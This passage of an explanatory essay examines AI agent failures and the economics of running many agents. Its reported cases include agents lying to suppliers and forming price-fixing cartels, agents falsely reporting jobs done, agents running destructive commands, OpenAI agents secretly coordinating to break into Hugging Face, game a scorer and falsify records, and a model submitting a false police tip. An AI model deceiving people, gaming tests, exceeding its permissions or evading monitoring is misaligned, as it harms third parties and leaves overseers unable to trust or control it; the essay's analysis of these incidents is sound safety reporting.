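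Claudius was good at finding suppliers for odd requests, and it refused to sell harmful items. But the shop lost money. For a time Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then bought many of them to sell at a loss.

Other losses had little to do with missing facts. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, even though they made up 99% of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant customers' requests. If so, a better notebook would not have helped much, since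 the employee had already told Claudius what was wrong.

The strangest failure began on 31 March, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee objected, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. When employees reminded it that it was a language model, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

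Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting that never happened, in which security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. After passing this explanation on, Claudius went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how it ended. The false note may have helped end it by giving the model a way to reconcile its earlier messages with being an AI. A false note that supported the story about Sarah could just as easily have kept the episode going.

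Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. It also required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

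Anthropic changed the model and the tools together, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed. Anthropic also admits that the customers, its own employees, had grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts.

Anthropic tried to keep the first agent focused on its goal by appointing a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set sales targets and enforce discipline. This clearly failed. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence" until people gave them firmer instructions. Both ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many of the same blind spots.

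Claudius remained easy to fool. One employee convinced it, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the new chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had won the job itself. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who got their own machine, did much more damage. Futurism reports that their agent started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

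### Agents of Chaos

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave twenty AI researchers access to six agents for two weeks and encouraged the researchers to break things. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run any command on its own virtual machine and had a memory that lasted between sessions, an email account and access to the chat service Discord.

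Shapira and colleagues counted at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and got into loops that used up computing resources. They accepted false identities and passed unsafe practices on to one another. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a job when the state of its machine showed otherwise.

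One of the Kimi agents, Ash, agreed to keep a secret for Natalie, who was not its owner. After Ash revealed that the secret existed, Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested other solutions. When Natalie kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account, and Natalie approved this twice. The reset cut off Ash's access to email, and Ash did not reliably check that the secret was gone. Ash put Natalie's request ahead of its owner's interest in a working mailbox, even though it hadn't forgotten who its owner was.

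The agents did little on their own during two weeks of continuous running. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check a list of tasks, and the agent can add tasks to the list or schedule others. These agents rarely did so, and usually asked people for detailed instructions instead. Even the instruction "check your email and respond when appropriate" took days to get right. At first an agent kept replying to messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. The researchers asked it to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually limited it to unread messages.

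One example is enough to prove that a failure is possible, but a study like this cannot show how often such failures happen, and Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate that. It also cannot show whether Opus or Kimi is safer, because the two groups of agents had different owners and ran on different servers, and their visitors chose what to try. To find out whether lasting memory caused any of the trouble, someone would have to send the same requests to agents with and without it. The researchers also ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let strangers talk to an agent directly, so OpenClaw users can avoid some of these problems by following it.

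### Which failures remain

The newer Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. With an average that high, few runs could have failed to sell anything, as Sonnet's worst one did. The research group Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. Opus 5 earned roughly 18% of that, but the comparison is rough because TechRepublic describes a competitive run, in which rivals can take sales.

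Newer models have not always done better. Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Fable 5, released soon afterwards, scored well below Opus 4.7 however much reasoning it used.

The main complaint in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) is that the model was dishonest. It lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but considered it later in the same run. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The model's reasoning mentioned that the customers weren't real, so it might behave differently in a real shop.

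Claudius gave up profit to please people, while Fable 5 deceived people to make a profit. Both neglected part of what a business owner would want, but Fable 5's deception is more worrying for anyone relying on errors to keep AI harmless. Backlund and Petersson chose to test agents on running a business partly because AI would need to acquire money in many of the scenarios where it becomes dangerous.

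A simpler kind of goal failure persists in programming. In October, Willison (2026) relayed a software team's account of asking GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. Everything stopped working because the model had secured the product's insecure features by switching them off, marking each one to be turned on again after the fixes.

Agents still lose track of facts when they run real shops. In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to open a shop with two human employees (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, forgot to schedule anyone for the opening weekend but found someone at the last minute (SFist, *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI*, 2026). It also told callers that it had ordered tea, which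 the shop doesn't sell, and repeatedly ordered too many candles (Resident, *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules*, 2026).

The shop lost about $13,000 early on. Luna estimated that it needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited a reporter who had visited and seen no customers. Luna isn't responsible for all of this, because people signed the lease, and rent is about $250 a day, half the break-even figure. Many new shops also lose money, and nobody ran a similar one with a human manager for comparison. A café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona started much better, judging by PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), though the novelty may have brought people in.

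*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) does include a useful comparison. It gave an agent 20 simulated vending machines, a shared warehouse, 40,000 yuan and 180 simulated days, with customer demand based on six months of sales from 99 real machines. Orders took three days to arrive, and each visit to a machine cost 35 yuan however much the worker loaded. Restocking ten items therefore cost 3.5 yuan per item, while filling an empty machine with 200 cost less than 0.2 yuan per item. Visiting every machine each working day would have cost 700 yuan a day. The agent had a notebook that survived compaction and received a daily report of its cash balance and the stock in each machine.

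Four of the five models earned less than an ordinary program that ordered stock by fixed rules. The five included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but neither company's strongest models. The agents received accurate figures every morning, so losing track of facts is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues found that agents attempted actions that weren't feasible, managed their stock commitments badly and had trouble using feedback to improve their policies. These are milder versions of persisting in a plan that doesn't work.

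The rule-based program didn't depend on remembering its goal, and customers couldn't persuade it to give discounts. An agent could get some of the same reliability by writing such a program to make routine decisions. AutoVend's tools cover orders, prices, stock, queries and notes, but not writing programs. Outside the test, an agent that can write and run code could use such a program, so poor results at running a business message by message may understate how long it could keep one going.

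## What many error-prone agents can do together

In the AutoVend test, one agent's bad decisions reduced the profits of one business. Running many agents can make up for errors in some kinds of work and multiply the damage in others. Anyone with enough money can start hundreds of agents on the same job and keep only the best result. But a company with many customers runs its agents so often that even very rare mistakes will happen regularly.

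### The arithmetic of many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If an agent has a 1% chance of success on each of 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. When the chance per attempt, *p*, is small, it takes about 3/*p* attempts to reach 95%, so an agent with a 0.1% chance would need about 3,000.

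A low success rate then mainly adds expense. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's simulated network cost $168. At that price, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000, and 3,000 about $500,000. Those sums would deter a vandal, but perhaps not a well-funded criminal group.

The same multiplication applies to mistakes. If an agent makes a harmful error in one session per million, a billion sessions will produce about a thousand harmful errors on average. That average holds even if the errors aren't independent, but a shared cause can make many of them happen at once. A thousand errors spread over a year might be a nuisance, but if a fault in a new version of the model caused them all in one afternoon, they could overwhelm the people who had to deal with them.

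### When more attempts don't help

Many attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. If each of 300 attempts has a 1% chance of success, about three will succeed. A check that wrongly accepts 5% of the failures would also let through about 15 bad results, so a result that passed would still be wrong about five times in six. A hacker usually has a much better check, since they can try a stolen password and see whether it works. With a reliable check, one right answer among thousands is enough, whereas voting on each step, the method that solved the Towers of Hanoi, works only if the right answer is the most common one.

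Treating attempts by copies of one model as independent is a stronger assumption than it looks, because the copies have the same weights. In each row of the table below, a single attempt at a randomly chosen project has a 1% chance of success, but the effect of making 300 attempts at that project differs greatly between rows.

| How the agent's chances vary between projects | One attempt | 300 attempts |
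|---|---|---|
| 1% chance on every project | 1% | 95% |
| 10% chance on a tenth of projects, none on the rest | 1% | 10% |
| Certain success on one project in a hundred, none on the rest | 1% | 1% |

Real agents probably fall between the first row and the last. When an agent attempted the same METR task several times, its runs usually all succeeded or all failed, which suggests that retrying often gains little. Using several different models might help, though on intuitive questions about pictures, models from different companies tended to fail for the same reason.

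A failed attempt can also end the whole project. Suppose that each failure has a probability *d* of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. Each attempt ends the project in success with probability *p* or in exposure with probability *d*(1 − *p*), and otherwise the attacker tries again. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is:

*p* / (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*))

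An agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 50% chance of succeeding before it is detected if one failure in a hundred exposes it, and about a 9% chance if one in ten does. If every failure exposes it, the chance is only 1%. Good detection therefore limits many error-prone agents far more than it limits one very capable agent that succeeds on its first attempt.

An attacker who doesn't care which target it hits can largely avoid both problems. Different companies have different weaknesses, and a failure at one doesn't necessarily alert the next. In one of Anthropic's security tests, a research model could not reach its fictional target. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and eventually broke into one company's application. A scan is not a full break-in attempt, so one in 9,000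 is not a success rate. But the failures evidently took so little effort that the model could get through thousands of them. It stopped later, when it found that the cloud account it had reached was unrelated to the test.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Mathematics suits large numbers of agents unusually well, because a wrong idea does no harm and a computer can check a finished proof. In September 2026, OpenAI used many agents to work on a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

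OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company had an internal model considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra and, on 1 September, set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so some tried to prove that flows stay smooth while others looked for a flow that breaks down. If the researchers had given every group the wrong version, all the agents would have shared that mistake.

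Work on an easier problem, the Euler equations, turned out to be important. These equations leave out viscosity, and nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on them and found a breakdown. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages in all.

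GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reported that Lean had confirmed the result while mathematicians were still digesting the 166-page paper. One bad step can invalidate a proof that long, and compounding errors would make such a step quite likely if nobody could check. Lean lets people trust the result without trusting any of the agents that produced it. Quanta Magazine also credited the Lean check with giving mathematicians confidence in the proof.

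OpenAI describes using Lean only at the end, so Lean can't be how the agents discarded bad ideas during the 88 hours. They could test some ideas by running code, and they could use one another's messages. People also made several important decisions, such as which problem to concentrate on and which results to pass between groups. OpenAI had started the project after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. The rumours turned out to concern work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work, though it can't completely rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

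It is hard to tell how much the large number of agents helped, because OpenAI didn't report a run with 100 or 1,000 agents on the same problem and switched to a more fully trained version of the model partway through. The Euler result suggests that a much smaller team of the same agents could do remarkable work. The large team was also expensive. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the about 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

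### The Hugging Face break-in

Two months earlier, a smaller group of OpenAI's agents had organised itself unprompted. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, without the safeguards of its public products. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Roughly 1,200 found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To do this, they got past restrictions meant to keep them apart and off the internet.

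Many of the agents were given tasks that they probably could not solve. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress told TechCentral.ie that roughly 200 impossible tasks had essentially triggered the incident. ExploitGym's designers had only suspected that some tasks were impossible, but OpenAI's models came to the same conclusion. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%.

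METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records and concluded that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers, as early reports had held. Within hours of meeting on the board, the agents could already produce an answer to any task without solving it properly. According to Forlini, nearly all their effort went into making these answers look legitimate so that the scorer would not flag them.

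#### Mistaken beliefs

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their assignment, but they reasoned badly about what that implied. One noted that breaking into outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The other agents' behaviour was poor evidence that this was acceptable. Most of them were in the same position and had the same training, and some were presumably copying their peers too, so even hundreds of them doing it would be little more evidence than one.

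Some of the agents' other reasoning was stranger. The group treated agents that had seen forbidden answers as "poisoned" and recruited them for experiments likely to ruin their own chances. One agent argued that another's sacrifice could "save hundreds", but the only benefit to those hundreds would have been a better test result. The agents also applied their scruples inconsistently. The group was breaking into a company, yet when one agent proposed contacting a real person through compromised access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. Axios reports that only a handful of the agents considered telling OpenAI what was happening, and none did.

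Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In an outside partner's test, the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had been connected to the internet by mistake. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked one company's real website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Those runs had the same weights and the same false information, so they mostly made the same mistake.

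#### Persistence

*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) traces the July break-in to 7 May, when OpenAI was giving an unreleased model tasks that should have been impossible under the rules of its test environment. Agents began leaving notes for one another on a message board. OpenAI found the notes and shut the board down in early July, but the agents set up another and carried on.

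The agents took roughly 17,600 automated actions at Hugging Face over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. We don't know how many of these failed, but a high failure rate would not have mattered much as long as the agents could keep trying. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI's abilities, told Brangham and Norris of PBS that developers have added loops that make the systems repeat things until they get them right. He still considers the agents "not actually that smart".

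The board also helped the project continue after individual agents stopped. Each agent had a limited budget, and when the agent that had created the board was running out, it passed its accumulated work to a new agent with more resources. In Vending-Bench, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote notes that it never reread.

#### Division of labour

The successor took charge and assigned jobs to others. Some agents worked on access to Hugging Face, while others altered the records of what the group had done. The group also developed its own management rules. When one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours, Forlini reports. The formula for independent attempts does not account for this kind of sharing. When agents share their discoveries, only one has to succeed at each stage for the rest to move on to the next.

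Suppose an operation has five stages and an agent has a 10% chance of completing each one. Working alone, it would complete all five about once in 100,000 attempts. If 50 agents attempted each stage and shared whatever worked, the chance of completing all five would be about 97%, provided that their failures were independent and didn't get them detected. These numbers are invented, and the Hugging Face agents were certainly not independent. But sharing is a major reason one agent's failure rate can be a poor guide to what a group can do.

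This breach doesn't show that groups of agents can beat alert defenders as easily. OpenAI was paying for the computers, so the agents didn't have to pay for their own. OpenAI's monitoring was also so poor that it didn't learn of the breach until about a week after it happened. When Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, which would have meant a much higher *d*.

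The evidence also has gaps. METR and Redwood had six days to investigate and looked mainly at one week in July. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that they relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, including one that had taken part in the hack. The investigators don't think it deceived them, but they can't confirm that. The AI readers sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong, and the original agents had tampered with parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. The broad outline is probably reliable, because OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated separately, but the details of the agents' reasoning are less certain.

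### Rare errors at scale

Most errors that matter at scale will probably look more like a false tip to the police than an organised break-in. On 18 July 2026, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted such a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

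In the message, Claude wrote that the sender remembered seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page didn't describe a suspect. Anthropic interprets the record as showing that Claude was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. This seems plausible, since an invented witness would be harmless in an exercise, but Claude didn't account for the recipients being real police officers.

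An Anthropic AI model made a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the department called unacceptable. The department found the tip marked as spam and said it had never reached homicide investigators. If it had, detectives might have wasted some time on it. If agents sent a thousand such tips, they could hinder many investigations, even though no single session would look like a disaster.

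Anthropic hasn't said how many pages Haiku visited, so we can't calculate an error rate from the tip. The model made other, similar mistakes. In a different evaluation, it was supposed to stop before finally submitting a form, but it submitted several because it expected another confirmation page first. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases the company had identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier security incidents. The company still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

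Finding rare errors is a large job. Anthropic's first search for security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The AI agent doing the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If Claude had wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the 9.2 million, people would have had to check 9,200 false alarms. A review that was too lenient could have missed a fifth incident without anyone knowing.

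The figure of four in 481 million doesn't measure how likely Claude is to misbehave when it has the opportunity, because the search covered many transcripts in which the model had no internet access or no hacking task. The rate was far higher in a UK test described in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope. These occurred in ten runs (about 8%), nine of them with Claude Mythos 5. In one case, the agent created false online identities and pressed a volunteer who maintained a real software project to approve malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

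AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and deliberately given them internet access, so the 8% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that hacking tests favour persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and that developers run them many thousands of times. Both make rare behaviour more likely to appear. But customers also tend to prefer an agent that doesn't give up, and they run their agents much more often than developers run these tests.

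### A faulty tool or a warning?

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, thinks talk of agents "going rogue" misses the point. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, he explains that a language model produces plausible text, which need not be acceptable as a plan of action. This weakness is annoying when a chatbot invents a quotation, but it can do serious damage in an agent that runs unsupervised for days, and explaining that damage doesn't require attributing intentions to the agent. Newport compares this to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog, hoping it will clear the garden, and then being surprised when it jumps the fence.

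Newport is right that an agent doesn't need hostile intentions to do harm. His account fits the Philadelphia tip well, as it does the cases in which Claude believed it was in a simulation. It works less well for Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer and concentrated on the tasks they couldn't solve honestly. If the main problem were unpredictability, we would expect their errors to vary more. Their shared aim looks more like something they learned from training that rewards high scores. OpenAI has long had to correct reward hacking in its models.

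He also contrasts these agents with AI systems that have caused no such scares, such as Tesla's self-driving software and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. But those systems can do far fewer things. AlphaFold would have trouble breaking into a company however it planned, so the comparison doesn't show that language models are the cause of the scares.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute takes a view close to Newport's. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American, adding that the phrase "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind an incident. She worries more about people who deliberately give agents dangerous tools. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks the same cases suggest a stubborn problem rather than one firm's mistake, because agents from several developers have taken routes their operators had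 not authorised, even though the companies have enormous financial reasons to prevent it. In some of AISI's runs, agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, so it is hard to argue that they only did what they were told.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cautions against treating the incidents as alike. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI had connected its agents on purpose. He says all the incidents involved a lack of monitoring.

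Others see the Hugging Face hack as an early case of what they fear most. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motivation will be much more capable in six months. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who was speaking for himself, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. In his view, a takeover attempt would differ mainly in that the agents would also treat people as obstacles to overcome and seek full control.

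An agent trying to stay in control has to keep defeating people who are trying to remove it, whereas one trying to get a good score can stop once it gets one. Christiano thinks an uncontrolled swarm of agents could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and might succeed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls such a short timetable an outlier even among people who worry about these risks. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition, but agrees that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

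If Newport and Martin are right about intent, companies could prevent most of the harm by watching their agents and giving them fewer powerful tools. On Cotra's view, companies will also have to change what training teaches agents to pursue, because capable agents will look for gaps in the monitoring. The Hugging Face agents had already begun to do this when they falsified their records, though they may have had no goal beyond the test.

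Capability may matter more than intent to the argument that errors keep AI safe. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

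This judgement is compatible with what happened in July, since the Hugging Face break-in was serious but far from a catastrophe. The review also supports a limited version of the original argument, because it suggests that July's models were safe largely because of what they couldn't do. That safety is weak because companies are working hard to remove those limits. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic had already raised its own estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but also that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Neither review covered newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

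## What it costs to train a frontier model

The limits that kept July's models fairly safe are expensive to remove. The most dependable way to make a model more capable has been to train it with more compute, and the largest runs now cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Some people think this cost means an AI could never pay for a better successor, although the final run is only a small part of a laboratory's spending, and the leading companies currently have more trouble getting chips than money.

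### Why better models have needed more compute

Developers judge pretraining by the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. If the model assigned probability *q* to the fragment that actually came next, its loss on that fragment is −ln *q*. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.3. The model's overall loss is the average over a large sample of text.

When developers enlarge a model and its training data together, the loss falls along a fairly smooth curve, known as a scaling law:

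*L*(*C*) = *E* + (*C*<sub>0</sub>/*C*)<sup>*α*</sup>

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, roughly six per weight for each fragment of text. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate *E*, *C*<sub>0</sub> and *α* by fitting the curve to smaller runs.

The table shows how much compute it takes to reduce the avoidable part of the loss, the part above *E*, in equal steps. It uses an *α* of 0.15, close to the value implied by measurements that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022.

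| Avoidable loss | Total compute | Extra compute for this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 10.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 72 |

Each step costs two to four times as much as the one before. If the first model cost $10 million to train, the first step would add another $10 million and the fifth would add about $700 million.

A small fall in loss can still matter a great deal, because an agent that is slightly more reliable at each step can complete much longer tasks. The scaling law doesn't predict how much a given fall in loss will improve reliability, so steeply rising costs don't necessarily mean that each extra dollar improves the agent's work less.

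The law also holds only for a fixed training method. Better methods can reach the same loss with less compute, and reinforcement learning can improve a model without following this curve. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, an earlier model. But including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to need a bigger final run than GPT-4.5 did.

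### The price of one run

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. A run ten times that size would take 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can theoretically do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If they do useful work at 40% of the theoretical speed, the run would need 2.5 trillion chip-seconds, or about 690 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $1.4 billion.

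Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same method to estimate what Chinese companies spend:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The cost estimate assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The chip is the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections to other chips.

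| Assumptions | Chip-hours | Cost of 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 40% utilisation, $2 an hour | 690 million | $1.4 billion |
| 35% utilisation, $1.50 an hour | 800 million | $1.2 billion |
| 15% utilisation, $3 an hour | 1.9 billion | $5.6 billion |

Wasted chip time can therefore matter more than the rental price. Training with less precise, 8-bit arithmetic would also cut each of these costs by about a third, given the roughly 50% higher peak speed that Denain and Wu use for models trained this way.

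Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* says the $2 price was about right in spring 2026. Computing had been getting about 30% cheaper each year, but then H100 rents rose 30% in four months. Chips can cost more when a company needs them quickly. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its operating loss that quarter mainly on compute bought under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute from its multi-year deals.

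Newer chips are faster than the H100. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of two million H100s, or about 2.5 H100s per chip. On these chips, the run would take about 280 million chip-hours instead of 690 million. It would cost less only if each chip rented for less than 2.5 times the price of an H100.

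The run would need about 320,000 H100s to finish in 90 days, or roughly a sixth of the computing power in that quarter's TPU shipments. A developer could use fewer chips for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. It expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because a company that trains for too long is stuck with its original chips and methods while competitors start later with better ones. After that, companies will need to use more chips at once to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

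Published estimates of actual runs are lower than $1.4 billion. Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates spread the purchase price of the hardware over its useful life and add energy, so they leave out the profit that a company renting out the hardware would charge. They also cover only models whose training compute outsiders can estimate. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI predicted that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which still looks plausible.

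### The rest of the bill

Before a company trains a model for release, it runs experiments at various sizes to find out what works, generates artificial training data, and trains some models that it never releases. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu attribute only 9.6% of that to the final training runs of released models. They put the share at 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai, which spent $216 million, and 22.6% for its rival MiniMax, which spent $141 million.

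If a final training run costing $1.4 billion made up the same share of research compute spending as at OpenAI, the total spending would be about $14 billion. At MiniMax's share, it would be about $6 billion. Both figures are rough because the shares cover all of a company's released models over about a year. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because one video model accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost. Excluding all its video models lowers the share to about 12%.

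The shares also measure spending rather than operations, and experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between tests. A company that already knew which methods worked could avoid much of the cost of experiments, so Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

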